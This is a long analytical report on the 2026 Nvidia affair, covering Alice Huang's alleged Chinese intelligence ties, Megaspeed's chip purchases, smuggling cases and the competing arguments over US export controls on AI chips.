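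He also thinks that controls on computing power have to keep spreading to work at all. The record so far fits this view, since the rules of 2023 and November 2026 each reached further beyond China's borders than the ones before. A hawk would describe the same history as the government closing one loophole after another. Both descriptions are accurate, but neither shows whether the next extension would prevent more harm than it causes.

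Mueller cites encryption, the scrambling of data so that only the intended reader can read it, as a precedent. In the 1990s the US government treated encryption as a weapon and tried to control its export, until businesses and campaigners forced it to back down. He credits the retreat with a more secure internet and American leadership in the market for encryption products. The case shows that a control imposed for security can do more harm than good. But anyone who has an encryption method can copy it for free, while AI chips must be made in one of very few factories. Controls on chips may still fail, but for a different reason.

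Some hawks agree that the controls have worked badly and conclude that Washington should run them better. Political Wire's *The Real Nvidia Scandal* (2026) quotes a Foreign Affairs essay by Kilcrease and Chilukuri, who describe American export-control policy as full of loopholes, weakened by incapacity and infighting, and without a clear strategy. They want the government to fix it before America loses its advantage in AI. Past leaks don't show whether tight controls would work, because the United States has never tightly enforced its controls.

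The history of the Big Fund partly supports the hawks. China launched the first fund in the series in 2014, eight years before the American chip controls, so Beijing already wanted its own chip industry. The controls may still have made Chinese companies more willing to go along with that goal.

The two sides disagree less about weapons than they appear to. Mueller grants that AI can play a part in weapons systems and intelligence analysis, so the purchases by Chinese military universities do not refute him, though they show that military buyers can buy in what he regards as a civilian market.

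In *Wait, Why Exactly Is It So Bad to Sell AI Chips*, Joe Wilkins (2026) makes a related challenge from the left. He writes that Republicans and Democrats agree these sales are bad but explain why only with vague appeals to national security. He thinks the government wants to protect an American-led economic order from one led by China and other rising countries. The official reasons given in 2022 were more specific than he allows and included particular military and surveillance uses. But the hawks do not hide the economic motive. Scissors and Wong list economic prosperity among Washington's stated goals and consider it a good reason for controls, while Wilkins thinks it needs to be justified.

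### A scandal with beneficiaries

In *Nvidia's China Contradiction Versus the National-Security Oligarchy* (2026), Tobita Chow asks who wanted Huang brought down. The piece was a guest post in the progressive foreign-policy newsletter Un-Diplomatic, published on 10 November, two days before the resignation.

He describes an alliance forming between national security officials and the leading AI companies. The officials hope that AI will give America an advantage in an arms race with China, and that rich technology executives will become political allies. The companies want protection from Chinese competitors and from popular opposition at home. They also want someone to rescue them if the AI bubble bursts, and the Pentagon could do that.

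Nvidia's interests only partly match those of this alliance. It makes most of its profit from the American AI companies, but unlike most of the American technology industry, it could also earn a lot in China. Huang therefore lobbied Trump to loosen the controls, and Trump, who wanted good relations with Xi for his own reasons, listened. According to Chow, this angered security officials in both parties, and the midterm elections of 3 November gave them a chance to act against a weakened president. They hoped that making an example of Huang would bring the technology industry into line and push the administration towards a harder policy on China.

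Chow agrees with the hawks that Huang lobbied against the controls and probably can't be trusted with national security, though he would say the same of the other AI executives. But he thinks the profits are enough to explain the lobbying without a spy. He also denies that the controls make America safer. Chinese leaders see advanced chips as essential to economic development, and one official statement listed the "right to development" alongside Taiwan among China's red lines. China responded with its own export controls, partly modelled on the American ones, including controls on the rare earths that American arms manufacturers need. Stuttaford fears the same kind of retaliation but still supports the new rule.

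People with very different politics have made similar claims about motive. Mueller says that a few big American companies lobby for export controls for protection from foreign competitors. Rhodium Group reports that David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, presented Huang's fall as a victory for allies of Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, and suggested that Huang's support for open-source AI was part of the reason. Anthropic does argue for tight controls on chips, which gives it an interest in the outcome but is not evidence that it or its allies had any part in the leaks.

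The timing has also made people suspicious. In the Newsweek newsletter *Nvidia's Jensen Huang scandal*, Tatlow and Feng (2026) note that people had been discussing the ties between the two Huangs for about a year, in the mainstream press, on Chinese-language social media and in reports by investors betting against Nvidia's shares. They ask why attention grew sharply only after the midterms, and what Marco Rubio wanted done when he wrote his memorandum. The questions are reasonable, since the scandal did grow just after the vote, with the New York Times report of 6 November on Alice Huang, but the timing alone does not show that anyone held the story back.

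Later events support only half of Chow's account. Six days after he wrote, the administration issued a much tougher rule, written by the Treasury and the National Security Council, so security officials did gain influence. But it is less clear that AI companies wanted Huang gone, since several of their leaders, including Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, supported his return. The industry looks too divided for an alliance against Nvidia.

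Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, Stephen Henriques and Steven Tian answer the argument from motive, although not in reply to Chow. They write that even without Megaspeed, the public record of serious security problems is growing, and that official endorsements of Nvidia do not erase it. Whoever leaked the story about Huang, and for whatever reason, federal prosecutors had already brought the Super Micro case. Chow's better argument is about future policy. No fact about smuggling rules out his goal of an economy that does not depend on AI for its growth and a security policy that does not depend on a technological arms race.

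He also complains that stories about female Chinese spies appeal to many men in Washington and Silicon Valley for racist and sexist reasons, and that in the jokes he heard, every woman who looks Chinese was a possible thief of secrets. Such prejudice could lead people to accept thin evidence about Alice Huang.

### Building faster

Shane Croucher, a senior editor at Newsweek, is the least opposed to restrictions of all these writers. He agrees with the hawks that China evades the controls because it is behind, but he does not believe any restriction will stop it. He therefore argues that America should build computing power at home even faster while guarding its chips aggressively, and use its larger lead to allow more time for work on safety.

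Croucher's figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation. Its central estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip before the H200, into China by the end of 2025. About 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and only about 10% in China, so Croucher concludes that smuggling has not closed the gap. The same figures also support the hawks, because by Epoch's estimate the smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

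The case for speed depends on AI doing AI research. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, and that most of the acceleration probably came from the company's own use of AI. Automated researchers run on chips, so a country with more chips can run more of them and use them to get further ahead. This counts against Mueller's expectation that AI will develop much as earlier computing did. But rivals may copy the leader's methods or make do with fewer chips, so its lead may not be permanent.

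Croucher concludes from this reasoning that selling H200s to China becomes harder to justify if each chip is worth more, a conclusion the hawks would welcome. *The Nvidia 'spy' was real, but China export controls are realer* (Tatlow, 2026), which Newsweek also published on the day his article appeared, argued that the truth behind the affair was probably duller than sex and espionage, and that export controls had simply been too soft.

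Some hawks turn the argument for safety against him. According to Rhodium Group, they argue that if self-improving AI is dangerous enough to need speed limits, America can safely slow down only if China does too, and that this requires the strictest possible controls. Croucher wants to use the American lead to gain time. But a lead provides time only if the leader is willing to give up some of that lead by slowing down, which is hard to do while racing ahead.

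### The facts in dispute

Some of these disagreements are about values, such as how much risk of conflict with China is worth running. Others are about facts:

- Whether Beijing directed Alice Huang. Lowry cites reports of her contact with a Ministry of State Security officer, and evidence that her business partner, Kang Wei, worked with the ministry. Global Rift's *The Man Nvidia Couldn't Let Go* (2026), from a small news site, says US officials have told Congress they have no evidence that Beijing directed the affair. Both could be true, because an intelligence service can exploit a relationship that it did not arrange.
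- Whether Megaspeed's hardware went to China, or stayed in Southeast Asia while Chinese customers rented it.
- How many chips smugglers have brought into China. Epoch AI's range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The higher the true number, the harder it is to believe that a few more prosecutions would be enough.
- How much business American companies would lose. This depends largely on how many American chips Beijing would let Chinese companies buy or rent if Washington allowed it.
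- Whether China would retaliate, and whether American industry could cope without its rare earths.
- Whether controls speed up China's own chip production. Rhodium Group estimates that, under strict enforcement, America would have 17 times as much AI computing power as Chinese companies in 2030 if Chinese chipmakers struggle, and 5 times as much if they do well. Under a looser policy the figures are 5 and 3. Strict enforcement therefore gives America the larger lead if the policy has no effect on Chinese chipmakers. If strictness makes them succeed and looseness makes them struggle, the lead is 5 to 1 either way.
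- Whether an early lead in AI lasts. Rhodium Group expects strict enforcement to double the American advantage in 2027, from 6 times China's computing power to 12. If AI that improves itself gives the front-runner a decisive lead by then, China's chip production in 2030 matters much less. If progress is more gradual, as Huang and Mueller expect, it matters a great deal.

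## Whether this was spying, and what would guard against it

Commentators have used "spying" for everything from an intelligence service cultivating a friend of Nvidia's chief executive to a Chinese company renting Nvidia chips in Malaysia. American law treats these activities very differently, and evidence of one rarely helps establish that another took place.

### Four activities

| Activity | American law | Allegation in this affair |
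|---|---|---|
| Recruiting a source | A foreign government's agent who acts in the United States must notify the attorney general; up to 10 years in prison for failing to | US intelligence officials believe that the Ministry of State Security recruited Alice Huang |
| Stealing design secrets | Economic Espionage Act of 1996; up to 15 years if the thief means to benefit a foreign government, up to 10 otherwise | The New York Times describes her as suspected of stealing Nvidia's secrets; nobody has publicly named one |
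| Buying chips through fronts | Export Control Reform Act of 2018; up to 20 years | The Justice Department is investigating Megaspeed |
| Renting chips abroad | Generally legal before the rule of 16 November 2026 | Megaspeed rented computing power to Chinese companies, including Alibaba |

An intelligence service can learn a lot from a source who steals nothing. Jensen Huang often discussed chip exports with Trump, and Chinese officials would have liked to know what the president was inclined to allow. The Economic Espionage Act treats information as a trade secret only if it is valuable because others don't have it and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. That would cover the design of an unreleased chip, but almost certainly not Huang's impression of the president.

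The law on foreign agents covers only those who act in the United States. Alice Huang lived in Hong Kong, and the best-known pictures of her with Jensen Huang come from Taipei. If she never did anything for the ministry in the United States, she could have been its agent for years without breaking this law.

An ordinary smuggler who breaks export law commits the same crime as an intelligence officer who does, so the Megaspeed investigation could end in convictions without establishing whether she was a spy.

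### The evidence about Alice Huang

In spring 2026 American intelligence agencies circulated a memo alleging that Alice Huang was an asset of the Ministry of State Security, according to Gulf News' *Could Nvidia's Jensen Huang be on his way out?*. The memo also mentioned her romantic ties with Jensen Huang, according to Hindustan Times' *US memo mentioned Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's ‘romantic ties’* (2026). The agencies had her under electronic surveillance and had picked up Jensen Huang on it, which gave them information no journalist could get. But the memo is not public, so outsiders can't judge how strong the underlying material is or how confident the analysts were. Two Newsweek articles from the same week describe the assessment differently. Tatlow's *What Kind of ‘Asset’ Was Alice Huang—and What Did China Want?* says officials "have concluded" that she was an asset, whereas Croucher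 wrote only that she "may have been recruited".

Tatlow explains that "asset" can mean an intelligence officer working under business cover, a willing recruit who takes orders, or someone whom the ministry draws in after a relationship has begun. Peter Mattis, a former CIA counterintelligence analyst who now runs the Jamestown Foundation, told Newsweek he thought it very unlikely that she was an officer. She had worked as a television journalist and a fund manager, and had no background in semiconductors. That would make her an odd choice for stealing chip designs, but not for finding out about Nvidia's plans.

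The most specific claim, which Lowry relies on, is that Alice Huang was in touch with a ministry officer from spring 2025 until autumn 2026. *US tracked Alice Huang's contacts with China spy agency during Nvidia affair* (2026), a New York Times report by Swan, Barnes and Haberman reprinted in The Straits Times, attributes this to unnamed people who know the intelligence reports. Their claim that her business partner, Kang Wei, worked with the ministry goes further, since a person can be in touch with an intelligence officer without working for the service.

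The dates cast some doubt on the idea that Beijing sent her to seduce him. She had known Jensen Huang since at least 2023, according to a report in The Information that Tatlow cites, and Kang had met him first, through the video game industry. If the ministry first approached her in spring 2025, she already knew Huang by then. But the ministry may have been in contact with her earlier, and American agencies may have noticed only when Washington began to look harder at Megaspeed. The Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records of its sales to the company in May 2025, according to The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026).

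During part of the reported contact, from June 2025 to February 2026, police in Singapore were investigating her and held her passport. She might have turned to officials at home for help, or they might have wanted to know what she was telling a foreign police force. Neither would make the contact innocent. But outsiders don't know what she and the officer discussed, and American officials are still working out how far her dealings with Chinese intelligence went.

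On 5 December a senior official, CIA director John Ratcliffe, finally spoke on the record. He "broadly confirmed" her ties to Chinese intelligence, in the words of a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *CIA Director Confirms Alice Huang’s Chinese Spy Ties* (2026). He was speaking at the Reagan National Defense Forum, where he also welcomed Congress's scrutiny of Nvidia, which few senior members of the administration have done, according to The News International's *CIA chief John Ratcliffe backs Nvidia investigation, warning of China's AI ambitions* (2026). Ratcliffe can see the underlying reports and had no obvious political reason to contradict the president, so his remarks are the best public evidence that the ties exist. Still, "ties" could mean anything from occasional conversations to taking orders.

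Ratcliffe also cited the duty of all Chinese nationals to share information with their country's intelligence services. Geraghty (2026), in *Enough With the Implausible ‘Alice Huang Might Not Be a Spy’ Spin*, dismisses people who still doubt that Alice Huang was a spy. But the duty is no better evidence about her than it was when Lowry cited it.

Others in the administration have been more doubtful, at least in public. Croucher reported on 13 November that the administration had not yet concluded that she was a Chinese spy. Trump said, "I don't know that she is a spy," and claimed that nobody in his government had told him of any such intelligence. Swan and colleagues report that advisers had told him at least twice, and that he made clear he did not want to intervene. Officials said he regarded Huang as a valuable ally and Nvidia as essential to the stock market, so his doubts are weak evidence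 about whether she was a spy.

Later in November the administration helped bring Huang back. He told senators that Vice President JD Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure Nvidia's board (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Officials could give such assurances and still believe that Alice Huang worked for Beijing, since an intelligence service can't do much with a relationship once it is public.

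The FBI's inquiry could settle more than any of these statements. With court orders, its agents can examine phones, bank records and travel, and find out which files Huang opened or sent. The FBI has not published any findings, and the existence of an inquiry shows only that someone thought the matter worth investigating.

The Ministry of Home Affairs' statement of 12 November, *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), says that police and customs officers began looking into Megaspeed and several other companies in February 2025. They suspected false declarations about servers that had passed through Singapore to Malaysia, and wanted to know whether the servers had then gone somewhere else. They did not investigate Alice Huang for espionage. A year later they decided that they had too little evidence to show that she had committed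 an offence over the declarations. But they found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in Megaspeed, so they issued a stern warning and barred her from returning.

The police had customs declarations and her own answers, but presumably no American intercepts. They also had trouble getting ordinary commercial evidence. According to the ministry, Super Micro gave limited cooperation, and American authorities have given little help despite repeated requests since July 2025. The decision not to charge her is therefore weak evidence about where the servers went, and no evidence either way about whether the Ministry of State Security was involved. Her misleading answers damage her credibility, but people hide their part in a company for many reasons other than spying.

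Nvidia's directors said at the start of their inquiry that they had no reason to believe company secrets had got out. They could check the company's own systems but not what Jensen Huang said over dinner. Huang knows what he deliberately told her, and in his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he again denied giving her anything confidential. But he can't rule out that she learned things in other ways, for example from an unattended phone, and he has a strong interest in the answer. His later assurances are also harder to accept because he first described their relationship as normal dealings with a customer.

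Beijing calls the espionage allegations "pure fabrication", according to The Hitavada's *China’s spy agency made advanced AI chips priority* (2026). Beijing would deny them even if they were true, and the diplomats who issue such denials may not know whom the Ministry of State Security recruits.

Desmond Shum, who spent more than two decades doing business in China, suspects that Alice Huang is mainly a commercial fixer and perhaps also a "white glove", a Chinese term for someone who fronts for hidden business interests (Shum 2026, *Alice Huang*). Chinese-language investigations of her earlier deals found intermediaries and layers of ownership that could hide who stood to gain, and Shum sees the same methods at Megaspeed. This would explain, without any spying, why a little-known company with an obscure owner bought so many chips. But his theory does not by itself explain her contacts with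 the ministry, which the Times reported after he wrote on 10 November. Shum's account and the spying account could both be true, because an intelligence service would be very interested in a fixer who knew Nvidia's chief executive.

Based on the public evidence, she likely had dealings with the ministry. It is uncertain whether she took orders from it, and nobody has produced evidence that the ministry got an Nvidia secret from her.

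### Firmer cases

There is better evidence that Chinese intelligence wants chips than that it ran an operation against Jensen Huang. On 21 November the New York Times reported that the Ministry of State Security had set up a working group under its minister, Chen Yixin, to overcome Western export restrictions. The group gathers intelligence on the chip industry and helps Chinese companies acquire and smuggle advanced chips. The report supports Lowry's unsourced claim about the ministry's role in smuggling.

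Faisal (2026), in *China's Spy Agency Ran a Secret Two-Year Campaign*, notes that the Times interviewed serving and former officials from Asia, Europe and the United States. Such varied sources make the report harder to dismiss as the work of one faction in Washington. But some of these officials may serve governments that want tighter controls, and the report does not show that the ministry was involved in any particular shipment.

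The day before, the Times had reported on links between companies associated with Alice Huang's family and state-owned Chinese defence contractors. About $3.6 billion of Chinese government money had flowed through companies linked to her family or business associates, some of it into data centres that received Nvidia chips. The Hitavada notes that the links were largely indirect and that the research did not establish that the Chinese military had used those data centres. The findings are a good reason for investigators to look at the companies, but they are not evidence that she was a spy.

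Two criminal cases show what stronger evidence looks like. Xu Yanjun, a deputy division director in the Ministry of State Security, posed as a representative of Chinese universities and invited engineers from GE Aviation and other companies to give talks in China. According to the Justice Department account that Tatlow cites, his colleagues copied the computers that visitors left in their hotel rooms during dinner. In 2018 a GE employee who was cooperating with the FBI lured Xu to Belgium, where police arrested him. He was the first Chinese intelligence officer extradited to the United States for trial, and in 2022 a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

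The other case involved AI chips. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding took thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and the data-centre systems built around them. He pasted the material into a notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. While he was in China, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building so that he would seem to be at work. To prove economic espionage, prosecutors had to show that he meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, and his application to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai helped them do so. They did not have to show that an intelligence officer had recruited him.

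In both cases the jury could examine what the defendant had done and what information he was after. Both cases also involved engineers, who have working documents that a rival could use. A chief executive is a better source on customers, supply and politics. If Chinese intelligence did target Huang, it may have wanted that sort of information, or more chips. In either case, the company's logs of who opened which design files would show nothing unusual.

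*The Case for Economic Espionage* (2026) reports that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, recorded 224 cases of Chinese-sponsored espionage against the United States from 2000 to 2023, about nine a year, and that more than half targeted commercial technology. The count includes only cases that became public, so it misses the most successful spies and tends to rise when the FBI looks harder. It treats a large hack and a clumsy approach to one engineer as one incident each. It also excludes attempts to smuggle controlled goods, so it doesn't measure the illicit trade in chips. The count is good evidence that China persistently spies on American companies, but it can't show whether one particular businesswoman took part.

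### Spying among allies

Countries other than China also spy on American companies. *The Case for Economic Espionage* notes that in 1996 the CIA told the Senate Intelligence Committee that France and Israel were doing so, as well as rivals such as China and Russia. French intelligence reportedly hid microphones in the first-class seats of Air France jets to listen to American executives. Pierre Marion, who ran the French service in the early 1980s, acknowledged that President François Mitterrand had ordered it to steal secrets from American technology companies.

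*Here's the thing about chip espionage* (2026), an opinion piece in The Straits Times by Han-Wei Liu and Ching-Fu Lin, applies the point to the chip industry. The members of Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that cooperate on chip and AI supply chains, want to keep their industrial secrets from China, but they also compete fiercely and snoop on one another. Companies in friendly countries can be rivals too. In 2025, for example, Taiwanese prosecutors charged a former employee of TSMC, the company that makes most of Nvidia's chips, with obtaining its secrets to help Tokyo Electron, a Japanese equipment maker.

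Hawks can fairly reply that French or Japanese theft costs an American company money, while Chinese theft may also help a military rival. Even so, a company that watches only its Chinese contacts will miss some of the people trying to steal its designs.

*The Case for Economic Espionage*, which appeared three weeks before the Nvidia story broke, concludes that America should spy back. American policy has long barred intelligence agencies from stealing commercial secrets to give American companies an advantage, and the essay proposes lifting the ban, with rules on who gets the information. This might help American companies catch up where China leads, but it would do little to protect Nvidia, which is ahead of its Chinese rivals and has more to lose from theft than to gain from it.

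### Guarding against spies

Few commentators asked for measures against spying itself. Lowry came closest when he urged companies to strengthen their defences. Most wanted to change the rules on selling chips or enforce them better, and Congress has had the same emphasis. The Senate hearing of 3 December was officially about export controls, and the chair, Tim Scott, talked about smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and remote access (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said the main questions were "not about who Mr. Huang slept with".

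This makes some sense, since nobody has identified a stolen secret, while Huang told the senators he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. But measures against spying cost little compared with lost chip sales. People who disagree completely about export controls could support these measures, because even someone who wants to sell China every chip it will buy has no reason to want China to steal the designs.

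The simplest safeguard would have been to warn Huang. American agencies can give a "defensive briefing", a warning that a foreign intelligence service may be targeting someone. Nvidia has said it trusted the government to tell it of any genuine threat, but Huang testified that he never received a briefing, and the Times reported the same. Officials may have had good reasons at first not to warn him. A warning can expose the surveillance behind it, and the recipient may tell the suspected spy. Investigators also might not have known whether Huang was a victim or a willing participant.

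Those reasons became weaker once the memo was circulating among senior officials in spring 2026, roughly half a year before the first newspaper report. A rule could require agencies to warn a targeted executive within a set time or record why they had not. A warning would not have guaranteed a good result, since even a month of headlines did not convince Huang that she was a spy, but he could not then have said that nobody had told him.

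**Disclosure.** Ratcliffe thinks Huang should have disclosed the relationship, according to Republic World's *CIA Chief Flags China's Intelligence Links In Nvidia Chip Controversy* (2026). Americans with security clearances must report close and continuing relationships with foreigners. Executives without a clearance generally have no such duty, though a company can write one into their contracts. But someone hiding an affair from a spouse will probably hide it from the security department too. A disclosure rule would still be useful, because a board could act on a breach without proving espionage. An executive who had reported a relationship would also be harder to blackmail with a threat to tell the employer.

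Background checks on staff would not have caught Alice Huang, who was a customer. Checks at hiring also miss people who decide to steal later. Against someone like Ding, a company does better to limit who can open sensitive files and look for unusual copying, though he evaded Google's monitoring for a time by using the notes app. Vetting by nationality or ancestry has a bad record. In 2022 the Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a programme to prosecute Chinese espionage, after several cases against academics collapsed and critics accused it of bias against people of Chinese descent.

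**Prosecution.** A trial can deter others and makes the evidence public, but prosecutors need a defendant they can reach and evidence they can show in court. Intelligence agencies would often rather drop a case than reveal how they learned something. Alice Huang's whereabouts are unknown. American prosecutors had their best opportunity while Singapore was holding her passport, because Singapore has an extradition treaty with the United States. But they would have needed charges ready by February 2026 for an offence that Singapore also recognised. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so a charge based only on those might have failed.

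Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had created the post of vice president of global intelligence and would strengthen its physical security, cybersecurity and training. Its chief security officer will now report directly to Huang. That gives the officer more standing inside Nvidia, but it is the wrong arrangement for the problem that brought Huang before the committee. A security chief who learns that a foreign service may be targeting the chief executive needs to be able to go to the board without asking the chief executive first.

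## How many controlled chips have reached Chinese users, and how

Some Chinese companies have rented restricted Nvidia chips that stay in another country, and others have obtained chips smuggled into China. Renting was generally legal until the rule of 16 November 2026, while shipping restricted chips to China without a licence was illegal throughout. Megaspeed certainly rented chips to Chinese companies and may also have shipped some to China without a licence, so it is hard for outsiders to say how much of its business broke the law.

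### Renting abroad and shipping in

A company that rents chips sends its data to a data centre abroad and gets back a trained model or a model's answers. The data usually goes over the internet, but Tom's Hardware recounts a Wall Street Journal report about four engineers who flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with 15 hard drives each. Each drive held 80 terabytes, for a total of 4,800 terabytes, to train a model on 300 Nvidia servers that the engineers' company had rented in Malaysia. Sending that much data online without attracting attention would have taken too long.

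Remote rentals brought no chips into China. They were generally legal if neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, according to *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). Some uses and some blacklisted customers remained off limits. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that BIS was mapping these rentals by August 2026, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to them.

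Smugglers need a buyer outside China whom the seller will accept, and a way to move the goods on to China. The goods often pass through several countries and front companies with doctored papers, according to The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear*. In one case, Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million worth of AI servers, declared as electric components, on their way from one Asian country to another, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

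Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) describes a more elaborate method. Unnamed sources told The Information that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek used Blackwell chips first installed in data centres in countries where Nvidia could sell them. They said that after server companies had inspected the installations, someone dismantled them and shipped the chips to China. If the sources are right, the inspections could have accounted for every chip and still missed the smuggling.

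Evidence that a Chinese company used a chip does not show how the company got access to it. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that in November 2026 researchers found traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models. Those traces are good evidence that the developers used Blackwells, but the chips could have been in Shanghai or Malaysia.

### How Megaspeed got its chips

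Three weeks after the October 2023 rule on buyers with Chinese headquarters, Megaspeed's ownership passed from Alice Huang's holding company to a newly formed Singapore company, according to a New York Times report that McGuire cites. Four days later, Megaspeed became an official Nvidia cloud partner, a status Grunewald describes as a public stamp of approval.

The dates suggest someone arranged the transfer with the new rule in mind. Reorganising a company to comply with a rule is legal as long as control really changes hands.

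Megaspeed had no customers at the time and no experience of running data centres. It ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash and $33 million in assets, and by November 2025 it had imported hardware worth about 800 times that cash balance. Young data-centre companies commonly borrow to buy chips once a large customer has promised to rent them, and Megaspeed's large customer was Alibaba, the Chinese technology group.

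Alibaba also lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral, according to a Financial Times report cited by Grunewald. He thinks this makes it look almost as if Alibaba owned the chips. Ownership would matter because a sale to Alibaba would have needed a licence wherever the chips went. But a lender with collateral does not own the business unless the borrower defaults, and no investigator has publicly said that Alibaba was the real owner.

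Nvidia had chances to ask questions about Megaspeed. In June 2024, Jensen Huang toasted the AI boom with several major Asian customers at a bar in Taipei, with Alice Huang beside him, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. Megaspeed would buy $2 billion of Nvidia technology within a year. When the newspaper's reporters visited its Singapore office in 2025, they found two employees and heard that most of the directors were based in China. Nvidia maintained that it had done its due diligence, that Megaspeed was a Singaporean company and that nothing pointed to illegal diversion, according to World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*.

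The sealed equipment that American officials saw in Malaysia was at Sedenak Tech Park, a data-centre site still under construction. New servers often stay boxed until a building or power supply is ready. However, a boxed server earns no rent and is much easier to send elsewhere than one installed in a rack.

The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gave the official chronology in a joint statement on 16 November. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024, after spotting suspicious activity, and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean police also carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed that month, to confirm that exported goods were where the buyer had said they would be, and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in the investigation.

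Chips kept arriving after the listing. Bloomberg reported that, according to Malaysian trade records, Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300s, a later Blackwell chip, in November 2025 (summarised in Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). Nvidia says the ban has held since June 2025, and that Commerce has allowed it to send only parts and replacement components. The shipment was worth $787 million, which looks more like equipment for a new data centre than spare parts.

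Nvidia may still have kept its word, because a "no sell" list does not bind companies that buy its chips to build servers. McGuire suggests that Megaspeed's later chips may have come from Aivres, which had been one of its main suppliers. Aivres is the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the Commerce Department has blacklisted. American rules did not prohibit selling AI chips to a Chinese firm inside the United States, so Aivres could get them without a licence.

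Nvidia's explanations seem inconsistent. In mid-November 2025 it told Bloomberg that it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off and was told no. That seems at odds with Nvidia having stopped selling to Megaspeed five months earlier, though it may have asked before June. Around August 2026 its general counsel, Tim Teter, told a White House official that Nvidia had stopped doing business with Megaspeed because of the bad publicity around Alice Huang, according to a person familiar with the call. The official chronology suggests a different cause, the government's request for records. In November 2026 Megaspeed was still an official cloud partner.

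Teter had also contacted the Commerce officials investigating Megaspeed in August 2025, and the two departments left this out of their statement. The Justice Department later took over the case at its own request, according to the New York Times account in Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). If so, Teter's intervention is less likely to have caused the transfer. Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book".

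Megaspeed denies smuggling. It says it cooperated with American inspections, and a law firm it hired will carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Because Megaspeed is paying the firm, the census will convince few of its critics unless investigators can check the results. Malaysia is separately investigating whether hardware imported by a Megaspeed subsidiary later left the country, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

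### The 50,000 chips

From 2023 to November 2025, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Bloomberg took the figure from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records, according to Crypto News Navigator. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 of them. That left about 50,000, or 37%, unaccounted for.

Stanciuc describes the gap differently. According to her summary of Bloomberg's later reporting, Nvidia told American officials that Megaspeed had bought 50,000 fewer chips through Nvidia's hardware partners than it actually had. Both versions could describe the same mistake. If Nvidia started with a list that left out 50,000 chips, its staff could have found everything on the list and reported that nothing was missing. Nvidia did say in mid-November 2025 that everything was where it should be.

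In December 2025 Nvidia said it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there. It later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, and Huang has said Nvidia "counted every one". But Nvidia has not said how many it found in those warehouses. It told Washington it had visited eight data-centre operators. Two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware, and Nvidia declined to comment on this to Bloomberg.

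At least part of the gap could have innocent explanations. The 17,544 chips that arrived in November 2025 may have come too late for Nvidia's first count. If the import total includes them, excluding them would reduce the gap to about 32,000. The missing chips also seem to have been mostly Blackwells, which were Megaspeed's newest chips and so the most likely to still be in storage. But Blackwells were also the chips that Chinese buyers most wanted.

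A full warehouse would show that Megaspeed had the chips on the day of the visit, but would not rule out a later shipment to China. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case are also a reason to check inside the boxes. Investigators need to match each chip's serial number against the sales records of Nvidia and its partners to settle the matter.

Published figures for Megaspeed's spending are $4.6 billion and $4.8 billion. The lower figure comes from the same customs records as the count of 136,000 chips. Bloomberg gave it as a minimum, and the records stop in November 2025. The origin of the higher figure is unclear. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) prints the two as a range without explaining the difference. The higher figure might include later shipments or use a different valuation of the hardware. The difference is about 4%, too small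 to affect the argument over where the chips went.

### Other cases

Most of the smuggling prosecutors have alleged does not involve Megaspeed. The joint statement of 16 November reports 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration, and Singapore has brought its own cases.

| Case | Amount | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers sent to OBON, Bangkok | About $2.5 billion | US prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 |
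| Aperia, Singapore | About 10,000 chips, $250 million | Chief executive has pleaded not guilty |
| Plot to send 600 chips to China | $170 million | US prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 |
| Hao Global, United States | Order for over 7,000 chips, about $160 million | Plea agreement |
| Purchases of servers, Singapore | 917 servers | Prosecutors charged an executive in November 2026 |
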